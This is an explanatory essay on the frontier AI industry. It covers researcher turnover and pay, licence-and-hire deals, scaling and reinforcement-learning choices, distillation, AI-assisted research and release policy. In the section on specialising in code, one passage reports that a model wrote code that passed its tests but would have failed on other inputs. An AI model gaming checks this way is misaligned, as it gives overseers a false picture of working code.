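Published papers explain how a model works better than they explain how to get through a training run. If the loss suddenly jumps in the third week, the team must decide whether to wait, return to a saved copy of the weights or change the settings. People who have seen the problem before are likelier to choose well. They also remember which ideas worked on small models and failed on large ones, and researchers rarely publish failures. Mistakes are expensive. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 processors for 38 days, which comes to

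16,000 × 38 × 24 = 14.6 million processor-hours

At $2 an hour, a plausible price for an older H100, that would cost $29 million, and Microsoft used newer chips.

Labs also publish less than they did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or methods. By April 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Hiring a rival's researchers is therefore one of the quickest ways to learn what it knows. California courts do not enforce ordinary non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can join a competitor within days. Trade secret law forbids taking code or documents but leaves people free to use their general skill and experience. British employers have more power to delay such moves. John Jumper, who left DeepMind for Anthropic in June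 2026, will probably not start work until 2027, according to Outlook Business's *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*.

Labs pay researchers so much because computing is so expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud services in 2025, so a researcher whose idea cut that by 1 per cent would have saved the company $160 million, though it is hard to know in advance who will have such an idea.

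### What the data on staff moves show

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to count how many of each lab's hires had stayed at least two years. Zeki, whose results Nolan reports, compared arrivals with departures among researchers and engineers, leaving out managers and interns.

| Lab | Stayed two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
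|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 | Not given |

A fast-growing lab has many hires for each leaver even if it is no better at keeping people. If its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, and it hires r people for each one who leaves, then

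share of staff leaving = g / (r − 1)

This gives annual departure rates of about 7 per cent for Anthropic and 21 per cent for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. SignalFire's retention rates imply that about 11 per cent of staff left Anthropic each year and 18 per cent left OpenAI. Both sets of estimates rely on public information, which can be incomplete, but both indicate that Anthropic loses people more slowly.

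SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It attributes part of the DeepMind figure to that lab's larger and longer-serving team. It attributes the rest to Anthropic offering more autonomy and a better culture, based on what employees say.

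Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki reported a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models because they made up 19.2 per cent of leavers but only 15.6 per cent of joiners. If two people joined for each one who left, however, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The newcomers may have been less experienced, but these figures do not measure experience.

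*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10 per cent of firms that attracted the most AI staff received 73 per cent of these moves in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. Yet the leading firms changed more often in AI than in other kinds of work. In the United States, about 73 per cent of the firms at the centre of the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91 per cent outside AI. The study counts any job that matches a list of AI terms, including jobs at banks and retailers, and its data end in 2022, as competition to hire chatbot builders was beginning.

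### Meta's campaign of 2025

After Llama 4 disappointed developers, Mark Zuckerberg recruited researchers himself, hosting some of them at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. One person thought his message was a hoax and did not reply for days. Zuckerberg also tried to buy whole companies. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, and talks with Thinking Machines Lab and the search start-up Perplexity failed.

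Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI in June 2025, valuing the firm at about $29 billion. Zuckerberg had reportedly been willing to pay $5 billion, and Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, had asked for $20 billion. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the investment as a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. The deal damaged Scale's business, because Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, then cut back their work with it.

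That June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior recruits had received offers of that size and that the figure covered the whole pay package. About two weeks after Altman spoke, Zuckerberg announced eleven recruits, seven of them from OpenAI and only one from Anthropic. The OpenAI recruits included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the new lab's chief scientist.

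The largest offers followed. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million, then accepted a reported $250 million over four years after meeting Zuckerberg. Kan and colleagues report that some offers exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI reportedly responded with special bonuses for about 1,000 researchers and engineers. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

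Some of Meta's recruits left quickly. By late August 2025, Ethan Knight had quit the core team after a few weeks, and Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had left the wider division. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) calls Meta's distinction between the two groups "PR hair-splitting". Zhao had reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI but stayed. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid recruits, joined from Thinking Machines in October 2025 and left in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new Muse models. Wang still ran the division in November 2026.

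Meta got back into contention with Muse Spark after its hiring campaign, but has yet to take first place. Fortune (2025) cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in which too many stars made results slightly worse, but it is doubtful how far that applies to training models. Meta also expanded its data centres rapidly during the same months, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new staff. The Scale deal cost the equivalent of about a fifth of Meta's capital expenditure for 2025, a large sum to risk on one executive and a few colleagues.

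### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the firm. The start-up uses the fee to repay its investors and continues with its remaining staff. The prices below come from press reports.

| Date | Buyer and start-up | Price | Who moved | What became of the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
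| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | $330 million | David Luan and about two-thirds of the staff | Continued as a much smaller firm |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept running its chatbot service |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others | Cognition, a rival, agreed to buy it three days later |

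Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection $620 million for a non-exclusive licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over Microsoft's hiring of its staff. Windsurf, which made a coding tool, had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. When OpenAI's exclusive negotiating period ended, Google immediately hired Windsurf's leaders. Most of the 250 staff did not move to Google, and many feared that their shares would be worth little until Cognition agreed to buy the company.

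Speed is one reason for the structure. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before they buy voting shares or assets above a set value ($119.5 million in 2024), and then to wait, usually for 30 days. Hiring people does not count as buying an asset, and taking a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, because the owner can still license the technology to others. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so buying them did not require notification. The authorities can still investigate such deals on their own initiative and sue to undo them.

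Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger under British law, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's cartel office also regarded it as a merger, but had no jurisdiction because Inflection did little business there. The European Commission dropped its review after member states withdrew their requests for one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal and questioned Amazon about Adept, and the Justice Department reportedly looked into Character.AI.

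These deals do not guarantee that people will stay. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI 22 months after the Character.AI deal. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, assumes that any required period of service had ended. Shazeer co-led Gemini while Google twice released the top-ranked public model, but $2.7 billion was a high price for that.

### What happened after people left

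By August 2024 only three of OpenAI's eleven founders still worked there: Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Sutskever had left to start Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, who had led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT, went to Anthropic. OpenAI still had the strongest public model in three later periods. It had grown far beyond its founding team and kept hiring experienced people. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists Google as the most common source of recruits for both OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by Meta.

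xAI lost its founders faster. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024, and Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left in August 2025. About half of the 11 researchers had left by the time SpaceX reorganised the lab in February 2026. Guodong Zhang, who ran image and video generation, and Zihang Dai left in early March, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing the lab. Ross Nordeen, the last of them, followed that month. Musk brought in Mike Nicolls from SpaceX's satellite business to run the lab, and SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in shares, which brought in a new group of software builders.

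Despite the exits, Grok was still competitive in the rankings in early September and slipped only later in the autumn. Losing the founders may have a delayed effect, because a model can take many months to develop, but the lab's repeated reorganisations could also explain the decline.

Google's loss of researchers in 2026 was also a poor guide to how its next models would perform. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5 per cent after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold and then Gemini, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind. Yet Google was back among the top three by November. The damage to its science programme may last longer, since that work depended on a small team.

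Some researchers have changed labs repeatedly. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned in early 2026 and joined Meta that August. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that because of such turnover, every leading lab keeps gaining new people while losing understanding of its own systems. Turnover also spreads methods, which helps explain why no lab's lead lasts long.

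### What keeps people at a lab

High pay persuades people to move, but the Meta recruits who left within weeks suggest that it is a weaker reason to stay. Shares in a fast-growing private company hold people better, because employees usually earn them over several years. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Allowing for the shares it sold to investors in its two funding rounds during that time, the price of one share rose by a factor of

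(965 / 183) × 0.92 × 0.93 = 4.5

An employee who held $1 million of shares in September therefore had about $4.5 million eight months later, before any dilution from new staff shares. Google has responded with special stock awards that employees earn sooner, according to Kahn.

The outside data support Amodei's claim that Anthropic's people stay, but his explanation is hard to test because the data cannot separate belief in the company's mission from the rising value of its shares. SignalFire's figures are mostly from before the steepest rise, which is some evidence that mission or working conditions matter. Schulman's case is evidence against this. He said he had joined Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but he left after six months for Thinking Machines.

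Researchers also want computing power. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that recruits asked for few people to manage and as many chips as possible. Outlook Business reports that shortly before Shazeer left, Google moved computing power from one of his projects to a DeepMind team in London. The timing suggests this may have been a reason for his departure, but he has not given his reasons. Jumper has not explained his move to Anthropic either. Kahn, who has interviewed him many times, doubts that money drew him there and thinks he saw a better scientific opportunity.

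Anthropic's stock market listing will help to separate these motives, because employees who stayed mainly for the money will have less reason to remain once they can sell their shares.

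## Choosing what to train

Full-scale training runs are so expensive that even a rich lab can try only a few big ideas a year, and its rivals may have moved ahead by the time it learns that it chose badly.

### How large a model, and how much text

Under the 2020 scaling laws, most of any extra compute was better used on a larger model than on more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way, on about 300 billion tokens of text, fewer than two per parameter.

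In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. The compute that a run needs, counted in calculations, is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The team trained more than 400 models and found that, for a fixed C, the loss was lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter. A lab with ten times the compute should therefore make its model about 3.2 times larger and use about 3.2 times as much text. OpenAI's researchers had shrunk the size of the weight adjustments on the same schedule however long a run lasted, which made extra text look less useful than it was.

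DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its older model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text, using roughly the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam, compared with 60.0 for Gopher, and needed much less compute to run.

Hoffmann's rule minimises the compute needed to train a model but doesn't account for the compute needed to run it. Meta expected many people to run its Llama models, so it trained small ones for far longer than the rule would suggest. The 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama beat GPT-3 on most tests. In 2024 Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times the amount given by the rule, and the model was still improving when training ended.

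OpenAI took the opposite approach in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, its largest model until then. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5 per cent of a set of hard factual questions, against 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o, but OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token. On a school mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 per cent, while OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3 per cent. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July. Larger training runs have still produced gains when developers combined them with other kinds of training. Gemini 4 is the latest example, though Google has not disclosed how much of its gain came from size.

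### Text alone or several media from the start

A transformer processes lists of numbers, and developers can convert image patches and slices of sound into such lists as easily as words. The cheaper way to build a model that can process images is to train it on text first and add a component that processes images afterwards. Google instead pre-trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together. It reported in December 2023 that the largest Gemini model scored 59.4 per cent on college-level questions with diagrams and pictures, compared with 56.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision.

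That gain was small, but the advantage is clearer in speech. ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models together, one to transcribe the user's words, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. With GPT-4 writing the replies, users waited 5.4 seconds on average. The model writing the reply received only text, so it couldn't detect a laugh or an anxious tone. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the chain with GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and sound, and the average wait fell to a third of a second.

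Training on several media has done less to raise a lab's rank, because most of the tests used in the rankings are in text. Claude could not read images until March 2024, the month Anthropic took first place in the user votes. This approach suited Google, which owns YouTube and Android, better than it would have suited a lab that sells mainly to programmers.

### How much reinforcement learning

In 2022 reinforcement learning was a small final step in training. Fine-tuning OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, took less than 2 per cent as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. Even so, people who compared the answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward came from human ratings, however, which are slow to collect and also favour answers that merely look right.

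OpenAI used reinforcement learning much more heavily to train o1, its reasoning model of September 2024, but did not publish its method. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. Its model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the training procedure makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. In a common version of the method, a right attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the procedure subtracts the average score from each. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for 0.75 toward making its steps more likely, and each wrong one counts for 0.25 toward making its steps less likely. Once 15 of the 16 are right, a right attempt counts for only about 0.06, so the model learns little more from the problem and the lab must find harder ones.

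A model can learn to reason without being given worked examples. The first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model started from a pre-trained model that scored 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and reached 71 per cent after training without any such examples. On the same competition, OpenAI's o1 averaged 74 per cent and GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent.

OpenAI and xAI then put far more compute into reinforcement learning. OpenAI used about ten times as much training compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1, and still saw clear gains. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, it showed a chart indicating that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. The added training put xAI in the lead, but only for a few weeks.

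### How long the model should think

A reasoning model can improve its answer by working for longer, and its developer has to decide how much of that work the customer pays for. In OpenAI's results for o1, the returns diminished quickly. The model scored 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, 83 per cent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a scoring program ranked a thousand attempts. Each step added roughly nine points, but the second took about 16 times as many attempts as the first.

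Anthropic let customers choose whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, answered at once or thought first, up to a limit they set. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, made this choice automatically, using a router that sent easy requests to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. The router failed for part of launch day, and Sam Altman admitted that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. OpenAI soon let paying users choose manually again.

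### Which tasks to specialise in

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and code suits it unusually well because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Programmers will also pay for help. Anthropic focused on code earlier and more heavily than its rivals. Its upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real bug reports, from 33.4 to 49 per cent. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also released a coding agent, Claude Code, and explained that it had put less effort into competition mathematics and more into the work that businesses give to models.

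Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from nearly $1 billion in December 2024 to $3 billion by the end of May 2025, and Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* named code generation as a main source of demand. *Meet the father of Claude*, on the investor site inter.capital, put Claude Code alone at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion three months later. In 2026 much of the company's growth came from businesses using Claude for software and office work, according to Hindustan Times. Google's engineers blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on neglect of coding, which suggests that giving coding less priority could set a developer back.

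A model trained on automatically graded tasks can learn to pass the checks without doing the task. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers for the tests but would have failed on other inputs.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

With Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta used a mixture-of-experts design for the first time in a Llama model and began pre-training on images as well as text. Scout, the smaller of the two models released, could supposedly take in 10 million tokens, or dozens of long books. Maverick had 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion were active at a time, and it learned partly from the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta was still training. Behemoth had about 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active.

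By the formula above, with active parameters for N, training Maverick on 22 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 16 times as many. Meta was therefore relying on better design, and on what Maverick could learn from Behemoth, to make up for a much smaller training run.

Developers were disappointed within days, only partly because of the gap on Arena between Meta's customised Maverick and the version they could download. On a programming test run by the makers of the coding tool Aider, Maverick solved about 16 per cent of the exercises, while DeepSeek's open-weight V3 solved 55 per cent. Meta's own account of Scout's training cast doubt on the claim about long documents, since the model had trained on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the advertised length. When testers gave the models long stories, the models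 lost track well before the limit.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, blamed Llama 4's uneven quality on cloud services that had not yet set up the models properly. Some early scores rose after fixes, but not enough to make Llama 4 competitive. A better-supported explanation is that Meta missed the largest gains of that winter because it had no reasoning model ready, seven months after o1 and more than two months after DeepSeek published its method.

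The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Meta made several mistakes in training Behemoth. Meta had split long passages into blocks in a way that hurt reasoning across them, switched the rule for assigning tokens to experts partway through the run, and struggled to clean the text from its own web crawler, according to the firm. These faults are plausible, but Meta has not confirmed them. The evidence about the test scores is firmer. Yann LeCun, who had by then left Meta, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

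Meta claimed in April 2025 that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers could not improve the model enough to justify releasing it. By July, according to the New York Times, the leaders of Meta's new lab were discussing whether to abandon it. Meta never released Behemoth, and in April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark in its own chatbots.

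### Distillation

Maverick's training on Behemoth is an example of distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distilled its fast Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger 1.5 Pro. A competitor can also use the method to gain some of the benefit of another developer's training run without paying for the run itself.

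Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but the amount is unknown. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that he first told OpenAI's lawyer that AI companies generally did this. He later added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate your AI", which could mean testing Grok rather than training it. His answers confirmed what *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* describes as a widespread assumption in the industry, that American labs distil one another's models to keep up. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, but the law on the matter is unsettled, according to Particle.news' *Musk Acknowledges xAI Used OpenAI Outputs to Train Grok in Federal Testimony*.

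The American labs have complained more loudly about Chinese labs. In February 2026 OpenAI raised DeepSeek's conduct with a committee of the House of Representatives. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Such reasoning is valuable training material, and OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users partly to keep it from competitors.

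Sixteen million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens if each ran to 2,000, about a five-hundredth of the text that Meta used for Llama 3. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for its top model's output at the time, they would have cost about $800,000. That is too little text for pre-training but plenty for the later stages, where a lab needs good examples of reasoning and tool use. The low price explains why the leading labs worry. A follower can use distillation to close much of the gap quickly, but it needs training of its own to surpass the model it copied, as xAI's heavy spending on Grok 4 suggests.

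Anthropic's prospectus estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. Mint notes that this probably includes other labs training on Claude's responses. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* puts the share at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion for the first nine months of the year, and says it also covers people who resell access and people in countries that Anthropic does not serve, such as Russia. Asianet Newsable points out that the company's amended filing did not separate out distillation. On the assumptions above, distillation on a hundred times the scale that Anthropic reported in February would have brought in about $80 million, a twentieth of the lower figure. Long agent sessions use far more than 2,000 tokens each, so distillation's true share could be larger, but resale and use from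 unserved countries probably account for most of the revenue from customers breaking the terms.

### Using AI to do the research

The newest bet is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" in its prospectus and says it has improved the company's compute multipliers, advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. Claude already helps run experiments, prepare training data, test models and review code, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

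The companies have mostly advertised their progress by the share of code that AI writes.

| Firm | Date | Share written by AI | What the firm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged into its codebase |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 90% | "Contributions" to its codebase |
| Google | Spring 2026 | 75% | New code |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in its repositories and some projects |

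Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, gives the Google and Microsoft figures and warns that such numbers are not always comparable. Even Anthropic's two figures measure different things. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its leaders' public estimate of 90 per cent or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 per cent covered only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude. The prospectus does not define a contribution or state how much of Claude's code people had to rework.

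The figures for output per person are even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the amended prospectus gives an average volume per engineer of more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If both numbers measured the same thing, output would have risen more than fivefold in three months. A few engineers who run very large numbers of agents may have pulled up the average, or the filing may count more kinds of code.

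Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster when they had actually taken 19 per cent longer. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any survey that relies on self-assessment. In June 2025, when AI was helping to write about 30 per cent of Google's code, Sundar Pichai estimated that it had increased the company's engineering speed by 10 per cent.

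Code can grow much faster than research because writing it is only part of the job. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If agents do 80 per cent of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. If they did that part instantly, the gain would still be only fivefold, because people would spend as long as before on the remaining fifth. Anthropic has already met this limit, since its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

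OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the research division was logging 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to these figures as one that finds something. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more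 chips by then, so agents don't explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

Over the previous six months, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the tasks they completed that would have taken a person four to eight hours, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il tirocinante di ricerca AI è realtà* reports. In November the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

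Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its research and development that Claude "leads". This rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, when more than 30,000 agents were working at any one time. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90 per cent of the work. Benaich notes that researchers still set and supervised the tasks.

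Agents are strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another trial, agents worked on an open safety problem, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible, using about $18,000 of compute, while two researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

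Models' judgement about what to try next is improving more slowly. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, and had models suggest a next step at each. A second model judged the newest Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent five months earlier. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

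Some academics doubt that this amounts to a turning point. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big companies were joining a "hype train". Evidence about finished models would address this doubt better than counts of code. Google supplied a little in May 2025, when it reported that its agent AlphaEvolve had sped up one calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, cutting the model's training time by 1 per cent. Anthropic has not published the size of its compute multipliers. It points out that the length of task that models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven, but larger budgets for compute and reinforcement learning could also have caused this acceleration.

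Anthropic's strong position in the rankings since June 2026 fits its claim that Claude speeds up development of its successor, but does not prove it. OpenAI and Google have stayed close, and Google has published far less about its use of agents in research.

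## Deciding who may use the model

Once a lab has trained a model, it can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected customers, sell access to everyone through apps and an API, or publish the weights. Most labs combine these approaches, and a firm may treat its strongest and smallest models differently.

### What each choice gives the firm

| Who may use it | Revenue | Influence | Safety | Secrecy |
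|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | None directly, but the model can speed up research | Little outside the lab | Outsiders cannot misuse it, though the lab's own agents can do damage | Strongest |
| Selected customers | A few large contracts | Strong with governments and big companies | The lab knows every user | Strong |
| Anyone, through apps and an API | Most of what independent labs earn | Strong with the public and software firms | The lab can filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model | Weights stay secret, but rivals can distil the answers |
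| Anyone, with the weights | Little, since others can run the model without paying | Strong with developers and researchers | The lab cannot recall the model or stop users removing its safeguards | Rivals can study the finished model, though not its training data |

The main safety argument for offering a model through an API is that the developer can restrict or withdraw access later. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep them for good, and can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The developer's control is a drawback for customers, who can lose access to a model overnight. Open weights also let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and let outside researchers examine what happens inside it.

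### From publishing to paid access

OpenAI first limited a release in February 2019. It published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, found no strong evidence of misuse, and released the full model that November.

With GPT-3 the restriction became permanent. OpenAI never published the weights, and in June 2020 it opened an API to a small group of users, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. OpenAI gave three reasons. Sales would pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. The second reason was sound at the time. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights fill

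175 billion × 2 = 350 gigabytes

which would have taken at least 11 of the largest Nvidia data-centre chips then in common use. But that argument applied only to people without such machines, and in September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had plenty.

### The Claude that stayed in the lab

Anthropic held back the first Claude in the summer of 2022, citing the need for more safety testing and its wish not to start a race. In a March 2023 essay, the company said it had put safety research ahead of public release, and that it felt able to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude went on sale on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic opened its own chat website that July.

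Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude put off the race by at most about five months, since ChatGPT started it on 30 November 2022. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later, while Claude was still in private testing. Anthropic may have given up a chance to become the best-known name in AI, though nobody can know whether Claude would have caught on as widely. The company was also small and would have struggled to find enough computing power for that many users. The episode is good evidence that the founders were willing to wait when they thought they were ahead, but weaker evidence of how they would behave with $900 billion of computing commitments to pay for.

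### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta offered the first Llama, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. That July, Meta let almost anyone use Llama 2 commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission, a rule that covered some of Meta's largest competitors.

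Mark Zuckerberg explained the policy in an open letter in July 2024. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. If outside developers adopted Llama, their tools and improvements would make it cheaper and better for Meta. Publishing the weights cost Meta little because, unlike OpenAI, it did not rely on selling access to models for revenue. He also argued that open models were safer, since more people could inspect them.

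These reasons had weakened by April 2026, when Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark to itself. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Llama had also helped competitors such as DeepSeek, which used it in January 2025 as the base for smaller versions of its reasoning model. Chinese firms went on to make the strongest open-weight models. By late 2026 Meta was charging for access to its Muse models, so publishing their weights would have undercut its sales. In August it released the small Muse Glimmer with open weights, which gives developers something to build on without giving away Meta's best work.

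xAI's record is similar. In March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters. This was the raw pre-trained version from the previous October, which xAI had not trained for conversation. In August 2025 it published a year-old Grok 2 model under a licence that forbade using it to train other models.

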